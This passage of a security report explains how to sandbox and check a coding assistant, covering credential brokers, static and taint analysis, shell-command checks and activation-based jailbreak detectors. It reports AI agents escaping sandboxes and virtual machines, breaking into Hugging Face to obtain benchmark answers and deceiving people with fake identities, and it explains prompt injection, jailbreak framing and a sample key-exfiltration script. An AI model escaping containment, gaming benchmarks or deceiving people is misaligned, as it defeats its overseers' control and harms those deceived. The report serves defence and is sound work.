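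An internal test at Anthropic shows why training the model is no substitute for this arrangement. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so the model had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

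A broker also has to check what each request does. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In one of its examples, a booking agent's permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. A broker that accepted any repository name would have the same fault.

### Why files from the sandbox stay untrusted

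A sandbox constrains a program only while that program is running. The files the program writes can remain afterwards, and software with far more privileges may later read them. If an engineer copies the assistant's output folder to a laptop, the code editor may load settings from it, the build system may run scripts from it and the version-control software may apply its configuration. Any of these files can contain commands, which would run with the engineer's privileges.

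Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026) documents this problem in current coding agents. Its main conclusion is that an agent's reach includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". Pillar identifies four kinds of failure: lists of forbidden actions that cannot keep up with a complex operating system, workspace settings that are really executable code, lists of safe commands that check a command's name but not how it is used, and privileged background services outside the sandbox. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that four tools from three vendors were affected. The attacks required a developer to trust a malicious repository, a risk that Pillar says developers who use these agents face every day.

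Anthropic had already found a similar fault in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company received three reports of project files taking effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. The fix in each case was to delay reading those files until the user had agreed.

For the coding assistant, the safest export is a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. The broker can reject a patch that creates symbolic links or changes files outside the expected folders. It can also hold back changes to build scripts, editor settings and dependency lists until an engineer has specifically reviewed them. The automatic tests for each proposed change execute the assistant's code again, so they should run in another sandbox without release credentials. Static analysis can then examine the patch, but the patch remains untrusted even if the analysis finds no problems.

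The same caution applies to text that returns to the model. A script's output may repeat a malicious instruction from the bug report, so the orchestrator should label the output as untrusted even though it comes from the company's own machine. Anthropic warns that notes and memory files are especially risky because the agent reloads them at the start of each session. An injection in one of these files could remain even after every sandbox is destroyed. Anthropic also warns against trusting one agent's summary more than its source material.

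### Checking a configuration with SandboxEval

A setting can fail silently. A firewall rule may apply to the wrong group of machines, or an update may restore a permission that someone had removed. Rabin and colleagues built SandboxEval to test for this from the inside. It is a set of 51 Python tests, each of which tries something that malicious code might do on a Linux system:

| Group | Tests | Examples |
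|---|---|---|
| Exposing information | 19 | Listing users, environment variables and folders |
| Manipulating files | 17 | Writing to protected files, changing who owns them |
| Communicating with the outside | 8 | Looking up a name, making a web request, sending email |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Filling the disk, gaining administrator rights, shutting the machine down |

The researchers tried the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform that evaluates AI systems and sometimes has to run code written by models. Dyff's configuration resembles the one proposed for the assistant. Each job runs in its own container under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with limits on resources and time. It receives read-only copies of its data, and the network policy blocks all outbound traffic except to a few internal addresses that the cluster needs.

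The test suite was designed to avoid causing damage in case the sandbox was badly misconfigured. Tests that only read information ran as written. For changes to files, the suite checked whether the user had permission but didn't make the change. For the most dangerous operations, it used harmless substitutes. Instead of filling the disk, for example, it checked whether random data could be written to a folder. Each test's result was accessed, denied or unknown.

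Dyff blocked every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation. Code could write only to two system folders, one for temporary files and one that mainly describes the user's own running processes. The tests also showed that the container's environment variables included keys and internal addresses, so the developers reviewed whether the container needed them. That finding alone would justify running the suite on the coding assistant, because people often leave tokens in environment variables by accident.

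When the researchers ran the tests on an ordinary research laptop, all the attempts at outside communication succeeded, and so did the forced shutdown. This comparison is important for interpreting the Dyff results because SandboxEval counts a test as denied whenever it does not produce the expected outcome, even if the test itself is broken. A failure in the sandbox is much better evidence that the sandbox stopped the test if the same test succeeded on an unprotected machine.

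The company should run the suite inside the actual tool runner after every change to the image, the firewall or the host, and write down the expected result of each test in advance. For example, reading the working folder should succeed, while reaching any address other than the package mirror should fail. It also makes sense to test the company's own rules, for instance by trying to upload a file to the mirror or asking the broker for a different repository. A perfect result would show that the settings work as intended, but it would provide little evidence about undiscovered bugs in the kernel or hypervisor, because SandboxEval does not try to exploit any.

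### The evidence that sandboxes fail

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether models could exploit such bugs. They built 18 containers, each with a known weakness, ranging from careless settings to flaws in the kernel. To succeed, a model had to read a file on the machine running the container. That machine was a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still isolated. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

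Leading models escaped reliably from containers with common misconfigurations. At the middle level of difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and none of the models first tested solved any task at the two hardest levels. In an update to the paper soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. All 14 of its failed attempts ended in a sandbox crash. An unexplained crash in a deployed system should therefore end the task and alert someone.

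These success rates do not apply directly to a well-maintained system, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape and did not monitor them. The benchmark does show that a capable model will probably find and use a known weakness if there is one. This is a reason for companies that run containers to apply patches within days. The researchers also advise treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

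A model may also be able to escape from a virtual machine. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped three times from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox, the last time after he had updated the software. Dinaburg works for the security company Trail of Bits, which had early access to the model. When he tested the agent against Firecracker, a microVM, it crashed the host but did not escape in the time he gave it. This was one engineer's test on one machine, but it supports choosing a microVM over a general-purpose virtual machine and suggests that even a microVM should run on a host with nothing valuable on it.

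Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports a demonstration in July 2026 that Claude Cowork could get out of its sandbox and reach files on a Mac. Anthropic partially mitigated the problem. The company has also acknowledged that Claude models have escaped from a sandbox to complete a task.

The most serious case involved OpenAI. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) reports that agents in the company's training and evaluation systems reached the open internet by late May and later broke into Hugging Face in search of a benchmark's answers. Agents under test at Anthropic and Google also reached real outside systems, but Green considers those cases a different kind of failure because an outside vendor's test environment had direct internet access. According to Techdirt, agents that AISI was testing created fake human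 identities and used them to deceive people.

The laboratories' own statements describe failures of organisation as well as technology. In its August post-mortem, quoted by Green, OpenAI said it was writing "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns" and deciding who could stop a run. In a statement of August 31, quoted in Alderson's *ai safety vs security*, Anthropic admitted that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and that those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

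The company's assistant may run a much weaker model than the ones in these incidents, but that only partly reduces the risk. If a bug report leads the assistant to run an attacker's package, the sandbox has to withstand whatever the attacker put in the package, and the attacker may have used a stronger model to write it. The company should therefore design the sandbox for the strongest attacker it expects.

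### Whether sandboxing can be enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote his assessment in September 2026 to referee a dispute about these incidents. Many security specialists held that the laboratories had simply built poor sandboxes. Many AI safety researchers replied that a sufficiently capable agent will get around any sandbox, so the only lasting solution is to build agents that do not want to escape. Two weeks earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had looked for a middle ground between the two camps in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

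Green agrees with the security specialists that the laboratories had not contained their models properly. In late May, for example, an OpenAI team saw one agent posting to an unauthorised message board and did nothing about it. He therefore thinks one cannot tell from the incidents whether the models or the infrastructure was at fault.

Green nevertheless doubts that better sandboxes would be enough, because useful agents need to get information by searching the web, querying databases and calling tools, and each of these connections can carry data in both directions. He compares the result to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The sandbox forces all traffic through these connections, but the traffic still has to be inspected. There is too much for people to read, so another model has to inspect it, and that model must be both capable and trustworthy. If nobody knows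 how to build a trustworthy model, adding one as an inspector doesn't solve the problem.

Green worries more about agents that never escape their sandboxes. OpenAI found that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents", and agents in separate sandboxes influenced one another by leaving instructions in shared storage. Green thinks a malicious message could spread the same way among personal assistants that read email and shared documents, with each assistant passing it on from inside its sandbox. He expects this to happen eventually even to Meta's assistant Muse, which runs in a container, keeps credentials away from the model and has its actions checked from outside the sandbox.

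Other writers, none of them responding to Green, offer three kinds of remedy. Dinaburg recommends smaller interfaces, meaning virtual machines with few devices, few privileges, short lifetimes and a fresh environment for each task. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* takes this idea further and points to seL4, a very small kernel that its developers mathematically proved correct in 2009. Such a kernel would make escapes much less likely. Defenders can also use the latest models to find and fix bugs in their own hypervisors before attackers find them.

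The second remedy is to run the tool runners on separate physical machines that have no other workloads and no route to the rest of the company's network. Code that escapes from a microVM then reaches a machine with little else on it. This is cheap for a company that needs only a few tool runners. The third remedy is to keep secrets out of reach, as the credential broker does, which reduces the harm even when every other barrier has failed.

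These measures address Green's doubts about the sandbox's walls better than his doubts about its gate, which controls what goes in and out. The gate is a smaller problem for the coding assistant than for an agent that does research on the open web, because the assistant needs only a repository, some packages and the text of a bug report. Its tool runner can work without general internet access, and ordinary software can enforce most of the gate's rules.

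Green's worry about obedient agents applies fully here. A hijacked assistant could propose a subtly harmful patch or send a colleague a misleading message, and the sandbox would not stop either, because the company opened both channels on purpose. The broker can narrow the messaging channel by contacting only the engineer who made the request and labelling the text as the assistant's. But the assistant's job is to produce the patch, so the sandbox has to let it through, and the company needs some way to judge the code itself.

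## Checking generated code before it runs

The coding assistant's scripts run immediately in the sandbox, for example to reproduce a crash. Its patches go to the company's repository and may run for years as part of the product. Static analysis can examine both before they run, but the company needs to check them for different problems.

### Vulnerable code and harmful code

When a script is about to run, whether running it would do harm matters more than whether it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit later. Code checks usually look for vulnerabilities, but a vulnerable script can be harmless to run. For example, a script that pastes a user's text into a database command can do no damage in a sandbox without a database. A script that reads a secret key and uploads it does harm, but it may contain no flaw because it does exactly what its author intended.

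Most static analysers look for mistakes by honest developers, so they can easily miss the script that uploads the key. Sending data to a server is normal for a program. *Agent Audit* (2026) points out that the widely used analysers Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL do not treat a model's output as a possible source of untrusted data. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) gives the example of three agent tools that all execute a command. The safety of each tool depends on which data reaches the command and in what security context, so the command alone does not show whether the tool is safe.

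Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* draws the same distinction. LlamaFirewall checks for insecure code with a single static analyser, CodeShield. For malicious code that an attacker plants through prompt injection, it adds two scanners that examine the agent's input and behaviour.

A patch needs both checks because an attacker who controls the assistant may add a vulnerability on purpose. An analyser cannot determine whether a flaw was deliberate, but the company has to fix it either way.

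### Following a secret through a program

Suppose a bug report persuades the assistant to include this function in a script:

```python
import os, requests

def report_crash(url):
    key = os.environ["SERVICE_KEY"]
    details = {"crash": "parser", "id": key}
    requests.post(url, json=details)
```

The function reads a key from an environment variable, puts it in what looks like a crash report, and sends the report to an address the attacker chose.

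An analyser first splits the text into tokens, such as names and operators. It then arranges them in an abstract syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together. Jelodar, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis*, call these steps lexical and syntax analysis. In simplified form, the tree for this function is:

```
Function report_crash(url)
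├── Assign to key
│   └── Read os.environ["SERVICE_KEY"]      (source)
├── Assign to details
│   └── Dictionary
│       ├── "crash": "parser"
│       └── "id": key
└── Call requests.post                      (sink)
    ├── url
    └── json: details
```

The simplest checks search the tree for forbidden elements. *SpatialClaw* (2026), which presents an agent for spatial reasoning, describes an analyser that rejects any generated code that touches files, uses the network or calls `exec` or `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. A separate text search catches ways of writing files that the tree search may miss. The analyser would reject the example because of its network call, so it suits only agents that have no legitimate need for the network. Narrower rules can also raise false alarms. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 tree checks to generated programs,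 and one of them repeatedly gave warnings because it did not recognise functions defined inside other functions.

Pattern rules are more specific. A Semgrep rule looks like a fragment of code with gaps and matches any code of the same shape. A rule that looks for an environment variable directly inside a `requests.post` call would miss the example, because the key passes through two variables first. Matching every `requests.post` call would catch it but would also flag harmless uploads.

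Taint analysis instead tracks data through the program. The analyser labels values by their source and carries the labels along as the program copies and combines the values (*Beyond Pattern Matching*, 2026). It reports a violation if labelled data reaches a sensitive operation (a sink) without passing through a sanitiser, a function that makes the data safe. Here a sanitiser might replace the key with a row of asterisks.

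| Step in the program | What the analyser concludes | Tainted values |
|---|---|---|
| Read `SERVICE_KEY` into `key` | An environment variable is a source | `key` |
| Build `details` | The dictionary contains a tainted value | `key`, `details` |
| Call `requests.post` | A tainted value reaches a sink with no sanitiser on the way | Verdict: block |

CodeQL can do this across a whole program. It stores the code in a relational database and traces data from one function to another (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, 2026), so it could follow the key even if a different function made the network call. The company has to supply the sources and sinks that match its own policy. For the coding assistant, the sources would include environment variables, credential files and private source code, and the sinks would include network calls and messages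 to staff. An attacker cannot avoid the label by sending the key a few characters at a time. *Silent Egress* (2026) makes this point about taint tracking in running agents, where even a harmless-looking four-character fragment keeps the label of its origin.

In a correctly configured sandbox, the key would not be in the environment and the firewall would block the upload. The check is still worthwhile because it protects the key if the sandbox is misconfigured, and it alerts the company to the attempted theft.

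### Checking packages and shell commands

Analyzing a script does not check the packages it installs, and the attacker got code into Cline's triage job through an installed package. Models also sometimes invent package names. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 19.7% of the packages that models recommended did not exist. Attackers can collect the most commonly invented names and publish malicious packages under them. The title of a re-evaluation on frontier models, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), suggests that newer models do better, but not well enough to ignore the problem.

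*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an agent that extracts every import and installation command from the model's code and checks each name. The check has to match import names to package names because the two often differ in Python. If a name appears to be invented, the agent asks the model to try again with more randomness, and after several failures it hands the task to another model. Checking that a package exists would not have stopped the attack on Cline, which used a real package. For the coding assistant, it is safer to check each name and version against the company's internal mirror of approved packages.

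Shell commands are harder to check than Python because the same command can be written in many ways. For example, an attacker can store `rm`, `-rf` and a folder's name in separate variables and join them only when the command runs. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker that first rewrites such a command in its plain form, then scores its structure, its effect, the paths it touches and its resemblance to known attacks. A command disguised this way to delete a folder of system logs got a weighted score of 0.975, above the refusal threshold of 0.35. If the checker is uncertain about a command, a language model decides. The checker refuses a command it cannot parse if the command contains a high-risk term.

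*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes checking each action against a list of permissions, which does not depend on recognising attacks. The orchestrator holds the list, and each permission combines a type of action with a condition, such as writing to files inside the workspace. The orchestrator resolves symbolic links and parses the command, then allows the action only if a permission covers it. The model cannot add permissions, even if a bug report contains instructions to do so.

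Both designs depend on the checker and the shell interpreting a command the same way, but the two often interpret it differently. *ParseGap* (2026) counts 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass coding agents' shell-approval checks. The orchestrator can avoid much of this problem by passing the program's name and arguments directly to the operating system, without a shell to interpret them again.

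### What an analyser cannot resolve

No analyser can correctly predict what every program will do. Suppose one could always tell whether a script will upload a secret key. Someone could then learn whether any program that uploads nothing ever finishes, by adding the upload as its last step and running the analyser on the result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program finishes. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others don't. An analyser must therefore miss some harmful programs, reject some harmless ones or leave some undecided.

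Python makes undecided cases common because a program can choose which function to call while it runs. In `getattr(requests, name)(url, json=details)`, the value of `name` determines the function. If `name` comes from a bug report, the analyser cannot determine whether the line sends anything. Analysers can also fail on ordinary code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Joern, an open-source analyser, failed to follow tainted data that a Python object stored in one function and used in another. Joern also missed some calls whose target depends on an object's type. The researchers had to extend it before they could use it on real agents.

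An attacker can create such gaps deliberately. *ACaM* (2026) presents a system for modelling what an agent's code can do, but it excludes code that modifies itself, components whose source is unavailable and code built to evade analysis. Those exclusions are reasonable for auditing software whose developer may have described it misleadingly, but they are not safe for the coding assistant, because an attacker may dictate the code it writes.

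When the analyser cannot resolve a call, the company can reject the code, which is safest but would block a lot of legitimate Python, including many popular packages. It can instead restrict the language so that fewer calls are unresolved, or let the code run and rely on the sandbox to limit the harm.

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines using a tightly restricted form of Python. The agent may not use `while` loops, classes or several other features of the language, and its approved modules are `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. If a program breaks the rules, the agent falls back on a plain database search, an option that a coding assistant doesn't have. *STELP* (2026) instead converts model-written Python into a form that a controlled system can execute. To test whether ordinary programs still worked, the researchers used a subset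 of 361 samples compatible with their configuration, so this method also limits what the model can write.

The coding assistant can combine these options. The scripts it writes are usually short and rarely need `eval` or function names computed at run time, so the orchestrator can reject scripts that use them and ask for plainer versions. The company's product is too large and varied for such rules. When a script calls the product, the analysis should stop at the call and leave the product's code to the sandbox.

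### Accuracy and speed on model-written code

CodeShield is fast enough to check every script. According to Meta's *CodeShield* page, it scans code in up to two stages, which together cover eight programming languages and more than 50 classes of weakness. The first scan takes less than 100 milliseconds. A more thorough scan, averaging about 300 milliseconds, runs only if the first finds something suspicious. In Meta's own products, the first scan was enough for about 90% of inputs.

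Its accuracy is less certain. The figures usually given for CodeShield are a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are really insecure, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. These figures go back to *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), where Meta's researchers labelled 50 model-written samples per language by hand. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, in *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, consider this method of detecting insecure code the main weakness of Meta's benchmark. Evaluations from 2026, which test other analysers, found much lower accuracy:

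| Source | Code | Analyser | Insecure share of the code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* | 50 samples per language | Meta's detector | Not stated | 96% | 79% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 1,080 samples from GPT-4o | Semgrep | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | The same samples | CodeQL | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus, three models | Semgrep and Bandit | 62–87% | 75–83% | 4–6% |
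| Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Semgrep and Bandit | 41% | 39% | 32% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy, three models | Semgrep and Bandit | 46–58% | 48–61% | 80–94% |

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked every sample by hand for one particular weakness. Semgrep classed 60% of the samples as secure and the reviewers 61%, but the two agreed on only 65% of individual samples. Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable samples, and about half of its alarms were false. Counting only the samples that both Semgrep and CodeQL flagged raised precision to 76% but reduced recall to 30%. CodeQL also had low recall in an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot, cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026). It found the target weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found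 it in 73.84%.

Lunghi and colleagues explain why recall varies so much between benchmarks. The weaknesses in SecEvalPlus often have no recognisable pattern in the code, so the analysers missed about 95% of the insecure programs. RiskyPy consists of tasks chosen because analysers raise alarms on them, so high recall is almost inevitable. Precision has to be compared with the share of all programs that are insecure. On BaxBench, attackers could exploit 39% of the flagged applications and 41% of all working ones, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable. The analysers used a standard set of rules, and a company could do better with a few rules chosen for its own product.

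All these figures are about vulnerabilities, so they do not show how often an analyser would catch a script that steals a key. That depends mostly on the company's own list of sources and sinks. The company should therefore write its own harmful scripts, including some that use the evasions described above, and measure how many the analyser catches.

Deeper analysis takes longer. The system in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* analysed 67 agent repositories in 50.8 minutes, or about 45 seconds each. That delay is acceptable for a patch that will wait for review, but too long to repeat for each of a dozen short scripts.

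### Proving that an action follows a policy

Another approach is to make the model write in a language whose compiler can enforce the company's policy. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system, TACIT, on the programming language Scala. A program can use a file or the network only if it holds a capability, a value that grants access. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses.

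Secrets come in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform a wrapped secret only with a function that holds no capabilities, so the function cannot send the secret anywhere. The earlier Python example would fail to compile here, because the code that handles the key also uses the network. The compiler also forbids reflection and unchecked type conversions, which could hide a capability, and a program runs only if the compiler can verify it.

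The researchers tested TACIT on a project with a folder of secrets, using 131 trials for each of two models. Neither model leaked a secret with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Most of the leaks happened when users asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be administrators. The planted injections were a weak test of the wrapper because they succeeded in only 3 of 240 trials even without it. The compiler's guarantee is a better reason for confidence because it holds however the model behaves, as long as the compiler and about 1,000 lines of supporting code are correct.

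The restriction had little effect on ordinary work. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, MiniMax resolved 41.7% of them with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. In simulated customer service, at most 7.93% of programs needed another attempt, and compiling usually took less than a second.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of check to prevent half-finished actions. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. Python would change the balance before reaching the error, but in LACUNA the whole action fails to compile, so the balance stays at 100. In a test of web research, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code before it ran.

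The guarantee does not cover other programs that the checked program starts. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that an external command is only as safe as the list of permitted commands, and they recommend adding a sandbox. This limitation is serious for the coding assistant because it has to run a Python product. A language like this could control the script that coordinates the assistant's work, but not the test suite that the script starts.

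The policy can also be wrong. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model turns a written security request into a policy program, and a verifier proves that the program meets formal conditions. The program then checks each action before it happens. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate company documents into Cedar, a language for access rules. In both cases the translation may not mean what the company intended. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) covers an extreme case, in which code passes verification because its specification is empty or always true. A person should therefore review the formal policy and test it on actions it should refuse.

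### Blocking, asking or repairing

When a check finds a problem, the orchestrator can block the code, ask a person or return the code to the model for repair. *LLM Security Guard for Code* (Kavian, Pourhashem Kallehbasti and colleagues, 2024) proposed LLMSecGuard, which sends an analyser's findings back to the model until the code is clean or the system reaches a limit on attempts. The paper described the design but did not measure whether it worked. Meta now uses the same loop with CodeShield, which rejects the assistant's patch if it contains a database query open to injection and then checks each new version.

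Lunghi and colleagues measured how well repair works. Their own method, Steering, runs Semgrep after each line, removes a flagged line and adds the finding to the prompt before the model continues. They compared it with FDSP, an older method that repairs the finished program, and with a model that criticised its own code without an analyser. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to analysers:

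| Method | Programs that work and are secure | Programs that work | Output tokens, compared with no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7 times |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8 times |
| Self-criticism | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3 times |

Repair made more programs secure but broke others. Self-criticism did nearly as well as the analyser-based methods but used far more tokens. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly with any method. These models could often replace an unsafe XML parser with a safe one, but tended to break programs that needed restructuring. The study did not include the strongest current models or agents that can run tests, which would probably break fewer programs.

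The models also relied too heavily on the analyser. On BaxBench, the specification required a server to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flagged this. Although the prompt gave the specification priority, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. The researchers recommend filtering out such findings before the model receives them.

A clean analyser report after repair is weak evidence that the code is secure. On RiskyPy, analyser-based repair significantly increased the share of working programs with no alarms in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge found a significant security gain in only 2. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found an even larger gap for PromSec, another repair method. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's output as secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and working when checked with several analysers and functional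 tests. The company should therefore check repaired code with its own tests and an analyser that wasn't used to guide the repair.

Letting the model repair rejected code is suitable for honest mistakes in a patch. If a script tries to send a key to an unknown recipient, the orchestrator should instead block it, end the task and alert someone, because a hijacked model can use each rejection to find a version that passes. TACIT can safely return compiler errors even to a hostile model, because any version that compiles still obeys the policy.

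An engineer should decide only the cases that rules cannot settle, so that approval requests stay rare. Each request should include the specific finding, such as "this patch sends customer addresses to a new server". The engineer can then judge whether the task requires this, which the analyser cannot determine.

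## Detecting abnormal prompts and activations

Static analysis covers only output that is code. The instruction that hijacks the assistant arrives as text, and nobody can list in advance every instruction attackers will write. Anomaly detection is meant to work without such a list. The builder collects examples of ordinary use, which are plentiful, fits a statistical model to them and flags anything that departs from it. In principle, this can catch a technique that nobody has used before.

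Anomaly detection works only if attacks differ from ordinary use in a property the detector measures. Much of the research is therefore about which properties to measure.

### Perplexity filters

Early filters measured how predictable a prompt was. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of n tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

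If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed using perplexity to detect attacks. Their filter suited attacks such as GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with something like "Sure, here is how to". The search optimises only for compliance, so the string usually looks like gibberish. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) that prompts optimised this way have high perplexity and are easy to detect.

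Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, and the attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity rises from 20 to about 447. If the same gibberish follows 380 tokens of ordinary text, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 27. A filter can avoid this dilution by scoring short stretches separately, but this would cause many false alarms for the coding assistant, because genuine bug reports are full of memory addresses, file hashes and garbled output that are also hard to predict.

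A fluent attack passes a perplexity filter because its text is as predictable as that of a harmless prompt. The title that hijacked Cline's agent, for example, was an ordinary English sentence. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal and change only its presentation. One example asks for a film script in which a character explains, step by step, how to cheat in an online exam. The filter cannot distinguish this from a request for a real film script.

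### Three ways to score an activation

A fluent attack may change the model's answer but still leave signs inside the model of what the user wanted. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which reflects the text up to that point. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a simple classifier at each layer to estimate whether the model treated an input as unsafe. On average, jailbreaks scored lower than plainly harmful requests but higher than safe ones, even though the classifiers had not been trained on any jailbreaks.

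Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. The software company has that access because it runs an openly published model, but a customer of a commercial API usually does not.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an activation x is from the average μ of ordinary activations, taking into account how the features vary together:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. Suppose there are only two features, which reflect how much code and how many error messages a bug report contains. Both average 10 with a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3 because reports with more code tend to have more error messages. If a report's features differ from their averages by a and b, the formula becomes D² = (4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7.

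| Report | Features | Departures (a, b) | Straight-line distance | D² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (13, 13) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 18 / 7 = 2.57 | 1.60 |
| B | (13, 7) | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 126 / 7 = 18 | 4.24 |

The two reports are at the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither has any extreme values. But B combines a lot of code with few error messages, which is rare. If the features follow a normal distribution, only 5% of ordinary reports have a D above 2.45, so a detector with that threshold flags B and passes A.

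The difficulty with real activations is the number of features. The covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 numbers each has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the builder has to estimate all of them from examples.

**Reconstruction error** uses an autoencoder, a pair of functions that compress an activation into fewer numbers (f) and then try to restore it (g):

R(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

An autoencoder trained only on ordinary activations learns their patterns and reconstructs other activations poorly. In the example, the best single number for describing a report is its position along the diagonal where both features rise together. The autoencoder reconstructs report A as (13, 13), with no error, and report B as (10, 10), with an error of 18.

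Liang and colleagues applied this score to the list of unsafe probabilities from their layer classifiers. The average AUROC across six kinds of jailbreak was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of three models that accept both images and text.

Farzam and colleagues apply a similar score to a request's framing, or the way it is presented. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of prompts, some with the same goal but different framings and others with the same framing but different goals. They used these pairs to train a small network to split an activation into one part that mostly reflects the goal and another that mostly reflects the framing. Their detector, FrameShield, rescales the framing part so that each direction has equal variance in benign prompts. It then removes the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variance and uses the squared length of the remainder as the score. If benign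 framings are roughly normally distributed, this score follows a chi-squared distribution, so the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate can be calculated from that distribution.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the better version of FrameShield classified 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 66% for an earlier detector called JBShield. A simpler version that always reads the last layer did worse than JBShield on Llama2-7B, with 58% against 73%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training pairs, so FrameShield might do worse on attacks written differently.

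**Distance to benign neighbours** is the basis of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that Zhang and colleagues built. MTK compares a new prompt with a fixed bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts the bank by distance from the new prompt and finds the position of the closest benign one:

r_ℓ(x) = the smallest k for which the k-th closest prompt at layer ℓ is benign

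If the three closest prompts are malicious and the fourth is benign, the rank is 4. To reduce noise, MTK averages the ranks of the ten closest benign prompts, so a prompt whose ten nearest neighbours are all benign gets 5.5. The ranks at all layers form a trajectory. Benign prompts tend to stay near other benign prompts at every layer. A jailbreak tends to start near the malicious prompts, because it contains a malicious request, and drift towards the benign ones in the deeper layers as the model moves towards complying.

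Zhang and colleagues fit an isolation forest only to benign trajectories, then use it to score the new trajectory. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any trajectory that it can separate from the rest in a few splits.

Across ten jailbreak methods and four models, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 and beat seven other detectors in 31 of 40 comparisons. It detected 93% of GCG attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

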